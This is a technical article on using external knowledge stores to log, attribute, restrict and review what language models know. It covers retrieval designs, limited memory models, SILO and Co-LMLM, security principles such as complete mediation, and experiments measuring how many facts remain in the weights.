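# Auditing and access control through an external knowledge store in language models

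## How a language model uses a knowledge store

Auditing and access control through an external knowledge store is an approach to overseeing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer keeps facts in readable records outside the model, and the model uses those records while it answers. Ordinary software passes the records to the model, so an operator can log which ones it received, cite them to the user, withhold some from certain users, and correct or delete them. Each of these operations is hard in most language models, which store most of their factual knowledge in numbers produced by training.

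Researchers have connected language models to knowledge stores in several ways. These leave very different traces, so how much an operator can see depends on the method.

### Weights and records

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The computation uses a large set of fixed numbers called weights, or parameters. Small research models have a few hundred million, and the largest commercial models probably have a trillion or more.

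To set a model's weights, the training program feeds it text, checks what probability p it gave to the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise p. This reduces −log p, which is called the loss. Suppose the text contains the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769". At first the model gives "1769" a low probability, and the correction changes weights throughout the network. Training on sentences about Corsica, birthdays and English grammar then changes the same weights again. By the end of training the model may well produce the date, but the date isn't stored in a separate place where someone could inspect, edit or erase it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe both facts and language patterns as "distributed across billions of opaque parameters".

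Researchers have found some single neurons (units inside the network) that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or code syntax, but most neurons seem to take part in several features at once, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. Models can also hold only a limited amount of factual information. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on teaching models to query a knowledge base, cites an estimate of roughly 2 bits of fact per weight, with patchy coverage of rarely mentioned people and things. At that rate, a model with 382 million weights could hold at most about 95 megabytes of facts.

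A knowledge store is a collection of records outside the weights that the model consults while answering. Each record has an address, unlike knowledge held in the weights, and may be a passage of text or a single fact in the form subject, relation, value. Retrieval selects records for a given query. A retrieval log lists which records the system requested and received, when, and for which user.

### Retrieved text in the prompt

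The commonest design, retrieval-augmented generation, puts the records into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, use a plain version of it:

1. Software cuts a body of documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar content get nearby vectors.
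2. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and finds the five closest passages.
3. It places the text of those passages in front of the question, and the model continues from there.

If x is the question, b the retrieved text and y the next token, the model computes P(y | b, x) instead of P(y | x). The design is easy to adopt because it doesn't change the model itself, so it works even with a commercial model whose weights the customer never sees.

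The log contains one question and five passages, which anyone can read, but it doesn't show whether the passages affected the answer. They can do so only through the model's input, and the weights still hold what the model learned in training, quite possibly including the same facts. Singh and colleagues measured something close to this overlap in models with 30 million to 3 billion weights. For the larger models, they compared a store of unseen documents with a store of documents from the model's own training data. The familiar documents still gave 72 to 92% of the improvement that the unseen ones gave. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a text available again, even when the weights have already absorbed some of it. In such cases, a log of retrieved passages can't establish whether an answer came from the passages or the weights.

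### Nearest-neighbour language models

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) use the store to adjust the model's output directly. They first run an already trained model over a large text collection. At every position, they save the vector the network computed for the words so far as a key and the word that came next as its value. A collection of 103 million tokens gives 103 million records.

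When the model is writing, the software takes the vector for the current text, x, and looks for the stored keys closest to it (1,024 of them in the main experiments). Each neighbour i counts in proportion to exp(−dᵢ), where dᵢ is its distance from x, so a near neighbour counts for far more than a distant one. Adding up the neighbours that share a next word y gives a second probability distribution:

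$$P_{kNN}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} \exp(-d_i)$$

Here vᵢ is the word stored with neighbour i. The final output mixes this with the model's own prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{LM}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{kNN}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "Napoleon was born in the town of", and the search returns three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, whose next words are "Ajaccio", "Ajaccio" and "Corte". The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the store gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.503/0.553, or 0.91. If the model alone gives it 0.20 and λ is 0.75, the mixed probability is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.91, or about 0.38.

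λ sets how much the weights contribute to each prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues apply λ to the store's term instead. In the notation used here, their best setting was 0.75 when the store held the model's own training text, and 0.35 when a model trained on Wikipedia used a store of books. Even at 0.35, the weights contribute to every prediction, so the model can still produce a word that no neighbour supports.

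One advantage of this design is that an auditor can calculate how much each record influenced the output. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), which used both designs to keep copyrighted text in a store and out of the weights, draws the same contrast between direct influence on the output and indirect influence through the prompt. The drawback is the size of the log. With 1,024 neighbours per token, a 100-token answer produces more than 100,000 entries, each identifying a place in some document where the wording was similar. Software could search such a log, but it is too long for a person to read.

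### Limited memory language models

Unlike these two designs, the limited memory language model of Zhao and colleagues tries to keep facts out of the weights, which requires changing how the model is trained. The aim is to leave in the weights only a reasoning core, the part of the system that supplies language and reasoning but few specific facts.

The work begins with the training text. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked up the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these examples, after a round of filtering, to train a smaller model that marked up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a store of 54.6 million records of the form (entity, relation) → value. It also left a lookup in the text wherever a fact occurs. With the special markers written as brackets, the Napoleon sentence becomes:

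> Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model then trains on the marked-up text with a masked loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and x with the subscript <t for everything before it. The mask mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. A wrong guess at the returned date therefore costs nothing, and training has no reason to push the date into the weights. Wrong guesses at "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" inside the lookup do cost something, which is how the model learns when to request a fact and how to phrase the request.

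The date appears again after the bracket, where the loss counts as usual, but the model can predict it there by copying it from a few tokens back. The mask removes an incentive to memorise the date, but memorisation is still possible, and the mask has no effect on facts that the mark-up missed. Facts that were meant to be only in the store but that the model can still produce from its weights are called residual knowledge.

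Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, an earlier version of the same paper, give the mechanics of a lookup in enough detail to follow one question through. A user types "When was Napoleon born?" The model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a marker that opens a lookup. It writes the entity, a separator, the relation, and a marker that calls for the value. At this point the software takes over. It turns the request into a vector and compares it with the stored records. If the best match scores at least 0.6 on a similarity scale whose top is 1, the software inserts that record's value into the text, and otherwise it inserts the word "unknown". The model picks up from there and copies the date into its sentence. With the lookup stripped out, the user reads "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." An operator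 who logs lookups would get a line like this:

```
2026-12-05 14:02:11 | user 0417 | requested: (Napoleon, Birth Date)
| matched: record 20931, similarity 0.97 | returned: August 15, 1769
```

The request and the value come from the paper's example; the time, user, record number and score are illustrative. A question about Napoleon's birthplace would produce the same kind of line, with (Napoleon, birthplace) as the request and Ajaccio as the value.

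Each line of the log holds both the request and the match. Matching is approximate, so a request about an obscure person can return a record about somebody with a similar name, and an auditor who sees the two side by side can catch the error. Failed lookups are logged too. The researchers had not trained the model for the case where a lookup returns "unknown", and if it gives a date anyway, the date comes from the weights. Any fact that the model states without opening a lookup also comes from the weights, and the log has no line for it.

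### Readable stores and stores of vectors

Some memories are separate from the core model but still cannot be inspected as a record. *MLP Memory* (2025) attaches a second network to the language model and trains it on the whole pre-training corpus to imitate a retriever. The system then mixes the two networks' predictions, much as a nearest-neighbour model does, but it retrieves no neighbours that a person could list. Because the memory is a separate block of weights, an operator could remove it but could not look up an entry on, for example, Napoleon.

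KBLaM, a system that *KARLA* discusses, falls somewhere between. It converts the entries of a knowledge base into vectors that the model's attention mechanism (the part that relates pieces of text to one another) takes in directly. Developers can update the entries without retraining the model. But the model attends to the entire knowledge base for every query, which restricts the method to small knowledge bases. It also means the system never produces the short list of selected records that makes a log useful.

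*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the limited memory model, is deliberately less readable than the earlier version. It keeps the returned values as text, each tied to a source document, but drops the written request. When the model reaches a fact, it emits a single marker, and the software uses the network's internal vector at that point as the query. This saves the tokens of a written request, and the store can hold facts that do not fit the entity-and-relation form. The new method extracted about 240 million records from the same kind of Wikipedia corpus, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of the old method.

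The log gets worse, however. For the Napoleon question it would hold a list of numbers, the text "August 15, 1769" and a pointer to a document. The auditor can see what came back and from where, but to find out whose birthday it is has to open the document. Feldman and colleagues call their memory human-readable and auditable, and that is fair for the values. It is not true of the requests. (Vectors as such are not the problem. Ordinary retrieval into a prompt uses them to search, but the question going in and the passages coming out are both text.)

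### The cognitive core

Much of the enthusiasm for a small reasoning core that keeps its facts elsewhere has little to do with oversight. Its best-known advocate is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who calls it the "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said he wanted models to "have less memory so that they have to look things up". People memorise badly and so have to find patterns, whereas language models memorise almost anything, which Karpathy suspects hinders their ability to generalise. He also argued that web text is so poor that big models use most of their capacity to compress it, and that a core of about a billion weights might eventually think well and look up the rest. Karpathy would still keep some basic knowledge in the core, because a model that has to look up everything cannot reason internally.

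In a 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced, Karpathy argued that developers need large models before they can build small ones, because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text and large models must help rewrite it. The engineer Sean Goedecke explains the practical appeal of a small core in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* It could run on a phone all day at almost no cost, and answering a question about one's inbox would no longer involve weights that encode unrelated facts, such as the order of the kings of England. Goedecke also doubts that the approach will fully work, since the ability to reason may depend on the many concrete examples from which a model learned it.

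Karpathy and Goedecke argue for a small core on grounds of efficiency, not safety. A core small enough to run on a phone that searched the open web and kept no log would give them everything they ask for, but it would leave an auditor nothing to examine. Leaving basic knowledge in the core doesn't hurt efficiency either, but no log will record when the model uses it. The builders of limited memory models want control as well as efficiency. Zhao and colleagues want a restaurant chain's customer-service agent to be unable to answer questions about prescription medicine. Feldman and colleagues list monitoring and auditing among the benefits of moving knowledge out of the weights, provided that people can still understand how the model uses that knowledge.

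## The safety argument and the conditions it needs

The hope that an external store would make AI systems easier to oversee is older than limited memory models. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed large stores of machine-readable knowledge to complement or replace "opaque, error-prone" language models. Drexler's follow-up post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022), explains why this might help with safety.

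The records Drexler has in mind are quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which are graphs structured somewhat like sentences, but with vectors in place of words. In a record of a dog chasing a cat, the vector for the dog could include details of its size and appearance that would take a paragraph to describe. Drexler first argues for an external store on grounds of efficiency. Language models have memorised the first 824 digits of pi, and he finds it implausible that training a trillion-weight network is the best way to store the 824th digit. He would put such details in a store and leave "intensively used skills and commonsense knowledge" in the network.

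The safety benefits come from giving each entity, concept or rule its own record. People could then find what the system holds on a topic and correct it, which Drexler compares to editing a set of statements. Many AI agents could also share one store, so a corrected drug dose, for example, would reach all of them without retraining. Drexler is more cautious about whether people could read the records. He expects training to produce fairly separate, meaningful units, but in the worst case he considers plausible, a person could tell that a record was about stars and not molecules without being able to tell what information it contained.

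Min and colleagues make stronger claims for SILO, which keeps copyrighted text in a store. They call attribution "inherent" to the design and say that data removed from the store is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". Researchers who build limited memory models also hope to control what an agent can talk about and to monitor it.

### Four promises

The hope is that an external knowledge store will let an operator log what the system uses, attribute its claims to sources, restrict what each user can learn, and review what the system holds. Each of these abilities depends on one assumption about the store and another about the model.

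| Promise | Premise about the store | Premise about the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Software writes down every request and every record it returns. | The model takes its facts only from the returned records. | The log covers every fact that went into an answer. |
| Attribute | Every record names its source. | The model makes a claim because a retrieved record supports it. | A citation tells the reader where the claim came from. |
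| Restrict | A permission filter removes the records a user may not see. | The model has no other way to arrive at those facts. | The user can't get a forbidden fact out of the system. |
| Review | People can read, correct and delete records. | The model's answers change when the records change. | Editing the store corrects the system. |

The conclusions follow if the premises are true. Engineers can check most of the premises about the store by reading code and records. The premises about the model are much harder to check because they depend on what training left in the weights and how the model treats the text it reads.

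### What the log leaves out

An answer depends on three inputs:

$$y = f(x, R, \theta)$$

Here x is the prompt, R the retrieved records, θ the weights, and y the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The retrieval log contains R, and most operators would also keep x. The log contains nothing useful about θ. The model uses the same weights for every answer, so a log entry for them would look the same each time and wouldn't show an auditor which facts came from them.

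Suppose two systems receive the record (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769, and both answer with that date. System A copied the date from the record, while System B ignored the record and produced the date from its weights. Their logs are identical, but if someone changes the record to August 16, A's answer changes and B's doesn't. Whether a record influenced an answer depends on whether a different record would have changed it, and a log covers only the record that was used. To find out, an auditor has to run the model again with a different record, or use a design whose formula gives each record's share of the answer.

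Min and colleagues call attribution inherent in both versions of SILO. That description fits the nearest-neighbour version better, because its formula gives each retrieved passage's share of a prediction. The other version puts retrieved passages into the prompt, so an auditor gets only a list of those passages.

The choice of records needs explaining too:

$$R = g(x, S, \phi)$$

S is the part of the store that the user may see, and φ stands for the retriever's weights or settings. The log contains the records the retriever selects but not the alternatives. If the model reads only five records and the retriever ranked one that contradicted the answer sixth, the log would not show that it existed.

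### Five conditions

Putting the two formulas together gives y = f(x, g(x, S, φ), θ), which makes the possible routes for a fact easier to see. It can come from the prompt, from the store, or from the weights of the model, and the retriever's weights affect which records arrive. The promises require the fact to travel through the store, where people can see it and stop it. That takes five conditions:

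1. The facts are really absent from the weights, including the retriever's.
2. People can read the records.
3. The model uses what it retrieves.
4. No other record implies a deleted or restricted one.
5. Nothing bypasses the check or the log.

Not every promise needs all five conditions. Attribution can hold even when the first condition fails, because a model that has memorised Napoleon's birthday may still take it from the record, as system A would if it had both. Restriction does need the first condition, since a model that has memorised a fact can give it to a user even after the filter has removed the record. But restriction doesn't need the third condition, because a model that ignores a record won't reveal what it contains.

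Restricting access doesn't strictly require readable records, only reliable labels, but review and attribution require readable content. With Drexler's worst-case store, an operator could withhold everything about chemistry, but nobody could check whether the chemistry was right.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Deleting the record of Napoleon's birth date achieves little if another record mentions that Ajaccio celebrated the 200th anniversary of his birth on August 15, 1969. This problem is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder mention systems that let users see statistics about a set of data but not the individual items, and they raise the possibility that users could work out the items from the statistics. Suppose a company lets its staff see only average salaries. If ten employees earn $50,000 on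 average and nine of them earn $48,000 on average, staff can work out that the tenth earns $500,000 − $432,000, or $68,000, without opening the tenth record.

A better reasoning core makes deletion less reliable. Drexler wants future systems to find "latent information", which their inputs imply but don't state. This is useful for most purposes, but it also allows a system to reconstruct what someone deleted. The operator therefore has to find everything from which the model could infer the deleted fact, including harmless records that reveal it only when combined with common knowledge in the weights. This is feasible for a password, since nothing else implies a random string. I doubt that anyone could do it reliably for a company's plan to close a factory, which leaves traces in budgets, calendars and job advertisements.

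### When removal is guaranteed

The conditions also determine when Min and colleagues' guarantee holds. Let d be a text that its owner wants removed from the system. Deleting d from S ends its influence if θ, φ and the rest of the store don't depend on d.

SILO comes close to meeting this by design. Earlier systems used the same data for the weights and the store, but SILO trains its core only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and keeps riskier text only in the store. Its nearest-neighbour retriever uses the core's own vectors, so it learned from the same low-risk text. To retrieve text into the prompt, SILO uses BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and has no trained weights. If a novelist withdraws a book that was only ever in the store, deleting it removes what the system got from that copy.

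The guarantee fails if the core was also trained on d, because deleting d from the store does not change the core's parameters θ. This is likely when a company connects a store of public documents to a commercial model already trained on much of the web.

The safety argument can also fail because of what the retriever has learned. Suppose a company trains its retriever on internal memos, and one memo reveals that "Bluebird" is the code name for a merger. The company then deletes the memo. A search for "Bluebird" may still bring up merger documents, because the retriever learned to place the two close together. The core was never trained on the memo and no remaining record states the connection, but a user can infer it from the search results.

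Copies also weaken the safety argument, because removing a text from the store does not remove it from the system if the core was trained on the same text. Min and colleagues measured an average overlap in word sequences of 17% between the core's training text and their test domains, compared with 28% for a conventional training corpus. Much of that overlap is presumably ordinary phrasing. Code is a bigger concern because some files may well have been in both the core's training data and the store. The core trained on openly licensed code from GitHub, the code-sharing site, while the GitHub store came from a broader collection. Min and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of GitHub's code has such a licence.

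Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the deleted text no longer affects predictions. The system may still produce the same content from other sources. In SILO's own demonstration, storing six of the Harry Potter novels made the one left out easier to predict. For example, when the test text from the sixth novel reached a mass breakout from the wizards' prison, the retriever found a passage in the fourth that supplied the name "Azkaban". The guarantee is therefore enough for an author who objects to the copying of one book, but an author who wants the system to produce nothing about the book's world would also need the other novels removed, and probably the reviews.

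### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The fifth condition is what Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about computer security, call complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

The part of a system that enforces the rule is called a reference monitor, a concept that goes back to James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). According to Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*, the US Air Force commissioned the study because it needed security standards for shared computers that handled classified and unclassified information at the same time. A reference monitor stands between subjects (people or programs) and objects such as files, and allows or denies every request.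 It has to be tamper-proof, and it should be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

None of these works is about language models, so their principles apply here only by analogy. The analogy works well for a knowledge store. The subject is the model acting for a particular user, the objects are records, and the permission filter can serve as the monitor. The filter needs the user's identity as well as the model's. If all requests reach the store under one powerful service account, the filter checks every access but still approves requests for records that the user has no right to see.

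The weights offer no such place for a check. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as building a wall with a guarded door around each separate object. Everything inside one wall gets the same protection, so anyone with the combination to a vault of diamonds can take any of them. Weights are more like a single vault. Nothing inside them corresponds to a request for one fact, so an operator can decide who may use the model but can't restrict access to a single fact, such as Napoleon's birthday. An operator can still filter questions and answers, but the filter must recognise the forbidden fact in every possible wording.

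Even a well-guarded store can leak through copies. Saltzer and Schroeder raise the case of an owner who withdraws someone's access to a file while that person is using it. In a chatbot, the conversation may already contain the record, copied from R into x, and changing the record's permissions in the store doesn't remove that copy. Saved summaries and cached answers create the same problem.

Drexler mentions a more permanent kind of copy in a footnote. A system can rely on a store "without constantly consulting it", because developers can train a network on the store's contents and use that network for common operations. This saves time but defeats much of the store's purpose. The trained network answers without a lookup, so the log doesn't record the access, and corrections to the store don't reach the network until someone retrains it. This is worse than remembering the result of a permission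 check to save time, which Saltzer and Schroeder already viewed with suspicion because the permission may have changed since the check.

They also recommend refusing access by default, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. The restaurant chain that doesn't want its agent discussing prescription medicine should therefore give it records on menus and opening hours rather than try to list every forbidden subject. They also describe ADEPT, a system that labelled each output file with the highest classification of any data that went into it. If a language model followed that rule, an answer based on one public and one secret record would be secret. Since the weights go into every answer, training on a single secret document would make everything the model wrote secret.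 That is too strict for most uses, but it explains why separating the store from the training data matters so much for restricting access.

Logging gives weaker protection than a filter because it records a leak only after it has happened. Saltzer and Schroeder thought tamper-proof records could help owners discover misuse, but noted that a clever attacker might undo the evidence. The log also needs its own access rules, because an employee who can't open the file on redundancies might still guess what is being planned from a log showing that the finance director had asked for it nine times in a week.

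### Would the knowledge move back into the weights?

All of this assumes that developers can keep knowledge in the store. A commenter on Drexler's post doubted it, citing "conservation of computation". Left alone, a learning algorithm would probably represent the world in complicated ways that people find hard to follow. If developers force it to use simple graphs of readable pieces and it performs just as well, the commenter argued, the obvious inference is that the complicated processing continues in the parts they left unconstrained. Training rewards useful knowledge wherever it sits, so trying to keep it out of those parts means working against the training process, which gets harder as that process gets more powerful. The commenter still thought the picture useful for understanding roughly what an AI knows.

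Drexler replied that he didn't understand the phrase, but agreed that the distribution of computation and capacity affects where knowledge ends up. He mainly disagreed with the idea of one general agent driven by one search algorithm, and expects many specialised systems instead. Learning to drive or to run a factory doesn't teach a system quantum physics, and developers can give each agent enough resources for its task, but not orders of magnitude more. Agents would draw broad knowledge from the shared store and send hard problems to cloud services. Drexler accepted that opaque networks would still handle skilled action and fluent conversation.

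The objection seems to me right about skills but much weaker about arbitrary facts. Nobody can write records that capture everything an experienced doctor does when weighing one symptom against another, so a model that does this well must have much of the ability in its weights. The same probably goes for its values. But a model can't work out a birth date from general principles, and if a lookup supplies the date whenever it comes up, training puts little pressure on the model to store it a second time. The objection also assumes that performance doesn't fall. Researchers can test where the facts are by disconnecting the store. If the model can no longer answer, its weights didn't contain a usable copy.

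Simple arithmetic supports Drexler's point about limited resources. At 2 bits of fact per weight, a model with 382 million weights can hold about 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million records in Zhao and colleagues' store. That is enough to pick out one possibility in about 16,000, while picking one day from three centuries takes about 17 bits. Many values are easier to guess than a date, but a model of that size probably couldn't absorb the whole store even if it held nothing else.

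That limits how much the weights can hold in total, but an operator with a secret to protect cares about a single fact, and even the small model has room for millions. With a trillion weights, the same calculation gives more than 36,000 bits per record, so lack of space no longer keeps anything out. Drexler's reply therefore depends on developers building small, specialised agents. So far they have mostly preferred to use one large general model for many jobs. And if a small agent passes its hard problems to such a model in the cloud, the answers it gets back may draw on everything in that model's weights.

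## Experiments on moving facts out of the weights

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model's weights is to train the model on text that doesn't contain it, but this can leave the training set unbalanced. Min and colleagues built SILO in 2023 with a core of 1.3 billion weights, trained only on low-risk text. In the main experiments, that text was 59% code and 27% legal documents, with hardly any news or modern books.

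### Perplexity and the price of SILO's design

Min and colleagues measured the cost with perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. The software runs the model over a test document of N tokens and notes the probability pₜ that the model gave to each token that really came next. Then it computes:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

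The comparison model was Pythia, an open model of about the same size, trained mostly on text with restrictive or unknown licences. The table shows the average over eight kinds of text that SILO's training data covered poorly, along with separate results for four of them.

| Test text | SILO core alone | Passage in the prompt | Nearest neighbours | Pythia, no store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
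| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

Leaving the riskier text out of training raised perplexity by 7.7 points. Nearest-neighbour retrieval reversed 7.0 points of that increase, or 91%, while putting a retrieved passage into the prompt reversed only 27%.

The 91% somewhat overstates SILO's performance. SILO beat Pythia easily on clinical notes and news, which makes up for large deficits on Wikipedia and books. Each kind of test text also had its own store, filled with up to a billion tokens from the same source, so SILO never had to search a mix of sources. Pythia had no store, and when given one it improves and does better than SILO. When Min and colleagues replaced SILO's core with Pythia and kept the same search vectors, most of the remaining gap closed.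 Replacing only the network that produces the search vectors made little difference, so broad training evidently gives the weights something that a billion-token store didn't replace.

The version of SILO that performed better is harder to audit. It nearly matched Pythia, but it leaves a thousand entries per token. The version that puts retrieved passages in the prompt leaves a log that people can read, but its performance stayed much closer to that of the core alone than to Pythia's. Both versions also run considerably slower than the core alone. Some of these drawbacks probably reflect the technology of 2023, since SILO's core was not trained to use retrieved text and received only one passage at a time.

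Perplexity is also a weak measure of factual knowledge because it counts every token. A store of emails improves the score by helping to predict greetings and signatures as much as names and dates. SILO's assurance that the core lacks a given fact comes from the choice of training text, and the perplexity scores don't test whether the fact is absent.

### Limited memory models with the store disconnected

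SILO's core model learned neither the style nor the content of news and novels. Limited memory models are meant to learn the style by training on the full text and masking only the facts.

How well facts are kept out of the weights depends on the mark-up. GPT-4o had access to the whole passage while marking it, so some of its lookups were for facts that could not be anticipated from the preceding words. To remove such cases, Zhao and colleagues dropped the lookups whose wording was hardest for a second model to predict, about a tenth of the total. The resulting store of 54.6 million records covers 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million differently worded relations. They then trained four models with 124 to 382 million weights, along with an ordinary version of each trained on the same Wikipedia text without lookups.

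Two of their accuracy tests also include scores with the store disconnected. For FactScore, the model writes short biographies of 100 people, software splits them into single claims, and ChatGPT checks each claim against reference text. The score is the percentage of claims that hold up. T-REx consists of 11,615 statements with the last item missing, such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the answer is "actor". The model passes if the answer appears among the first five words it writes. These are the results for the largest model, and they are the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper:

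| Test | Ordinary twin | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (%) | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| T-REx exact match (%) | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

With the store on, the model came close to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which scored 34.0 and 60.5. The researchers helped the model by raising the odds of a lookup in the biographies and forcing one at the blank in T-REx.

Zhao and colleagues take the drop in score when the store is disconnected as evidence that the model retrieves facts rather than memorising them. But the drop measures how much the model gains from the store. A better test of what remains in the weights is to compare the disconnected model with its ordinary twin, whose training rewarded memorising facts. On T-REx, the disconnected model still got 74% of its twin's score, and the three smaller models got 75 to 81% of theirs. Disconnecting the store would therefore not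 reliably keep facts from a user. Zhao and colleagues accept that "some knowledge still remains unremoved".

### Guesses, missed facts and unfamiliar formats

That 74% isn't a measurement of residual knowledge, because a model can be right without knowing the fact. If A stands for accuracy, the share of memorised facts that survived is closer to:

$$r = \frac{A_{off} - A_{guess}}{A_{ordinary} - A_{guess}}$$

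A_guess is the score of a model that writes equally well but was never trained on the facts. If A_guess is zero, r is 74%. If it is 20, r is 18.5/32, or 58%, and if it is 30, r is 8.5/22, or 39%. The residue r falls to zero only if guessing accounts for the whole 38.5. Zhao and colleagues did not test such a model as a control, so their results are compatible with anything from a small residue to a very large one.

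Guessing surely accounts for some of the correct answers. An Indian born in 1968 who appears in an encyclopaedia is likely to have one of a small number of occupations, and five words leave room for more than one guess. Another record in the store places Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, in Kagoshima Prefecture, which the model can infer from the name. The store's advantage also depends on the scoring. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also reported how often the first token was right. On that stricter measure, the largest model scored 34.6 with its store and the comparable ordinary model scored 34.5, so the advantage almost disappeared.

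FactScore is even less useful for this purpose. The 124-million-parameter model scored 14.9 with its store off, while its ordinary counterpart scored 10.7. Hiding facts during training is very unlikely to have taught the model more of them. A more likely explanation is that FactScore measures the percentage of claims that are true, so a biography full of safe, vague statements scores higher than one full of wrong dates.

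By contrast, when the mark-up misses a fact, real knowledge of it remains in the weights. If a fact is mentioned twice and only one mention has a lookup, the other may be enough for the model to learn it.

A low score with the store off can also underestimate what the weights contain. A limited memory model has nearly always seen a lookup just before a fact, so writing without lookups is unfamiliar, and it may fail to produce facts that are in its weights. A stricter test would fine-tune the disconnected model on some plain questions and answers, then check whether it could answer questions that the fine-tuning hadn't covered.

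The best evidence that masking itself works comes from training on invented authors, whose details could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The loss on those details fell quickly in ordinary training and stayed high in masked training. This evidence is limited, because the loss measures how well the model predicts a value inside a lookup, and masked training does not train the model to make that prediction.

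### Co-LMLM and the largest scale so far

Feldman and colleagues ran a broader version of the store-off test on Co-LMLM, using software to make it practically impossible for the model to generate lookup markers. Their largest model has 360 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of educational web text. Their largest store has 2.2 billion records, but the accuracy tests below used the 240-million-record Wikipedia store.

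| Test (%) | Ordinary twin | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (rarely viewed topics) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The store greatly improves accuracy on SimpleQA, where this tiny model matched GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model. But SimpleQA can't show whether a model this small still holds facts in its weights, because its ordinary twin also gets almost every question wrong. PopQA is a poor test of this too. The smallest ordinary model scored 15.2 on PopQA despite getting only one SimpleQA question in a thousand right, so much of that score probably comes from guessing things like occupations and musical genres. With the store disconnected, the limited memory models scored within three points of their ordinary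 twins on PopQA, but this may only mean that both were guessing.

TriviaQA and T-REx are more informative. The disconnected model got about half of its twin's score on TriviaQA and two thirds on T-REx. The reduction on T-REx is larger than in any of Zhao and colleagues' models, though the training set-ups differ. Both scores are still much higher than we would expect from a core that held no facts.

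Training on more text seems to leave more facts in the weights. With the store off, a model of the same size trained only on Wikipedia scored 6.0 on TriviaQA and 27.4 on T-REx. Adding the web text raised those scores to 9.2 and 33.3. The extra text may also have made the model better at guessing, but either way, an operator who wants to withhold facts would have a model that answers more questions correctly without the store.

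Feldman and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 check the opening sections of 25 Wikipedia articles for facts their mark-up had missed. It counted 723 facts, of which the annotators had missed 19, or 2.6%. That rate is low, but if it held for the whole Wikipedia corpus, roughly 6 million mentions of facts would have gone into training unmasked. Separately, in about 2% of the annotations, the question written to train the retriever revealed a fact, which Feldman and colleagues say puts that fact into the weights.

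A model may not consult its store even when the store is well stocked. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised the largest model's TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3. When asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, this model looked up the year, the genre and the director but never the screenwriter; a forced lookup found the name.

Moving facts out of the weights doesn't appear to have hurt the model's other abilities much. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its ordinary counterpart 55.0%. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found similarly close scores, 37.8% and 37.7%, but random guessing would have scored 30.7% on their tests, so their models had little ability to lose.

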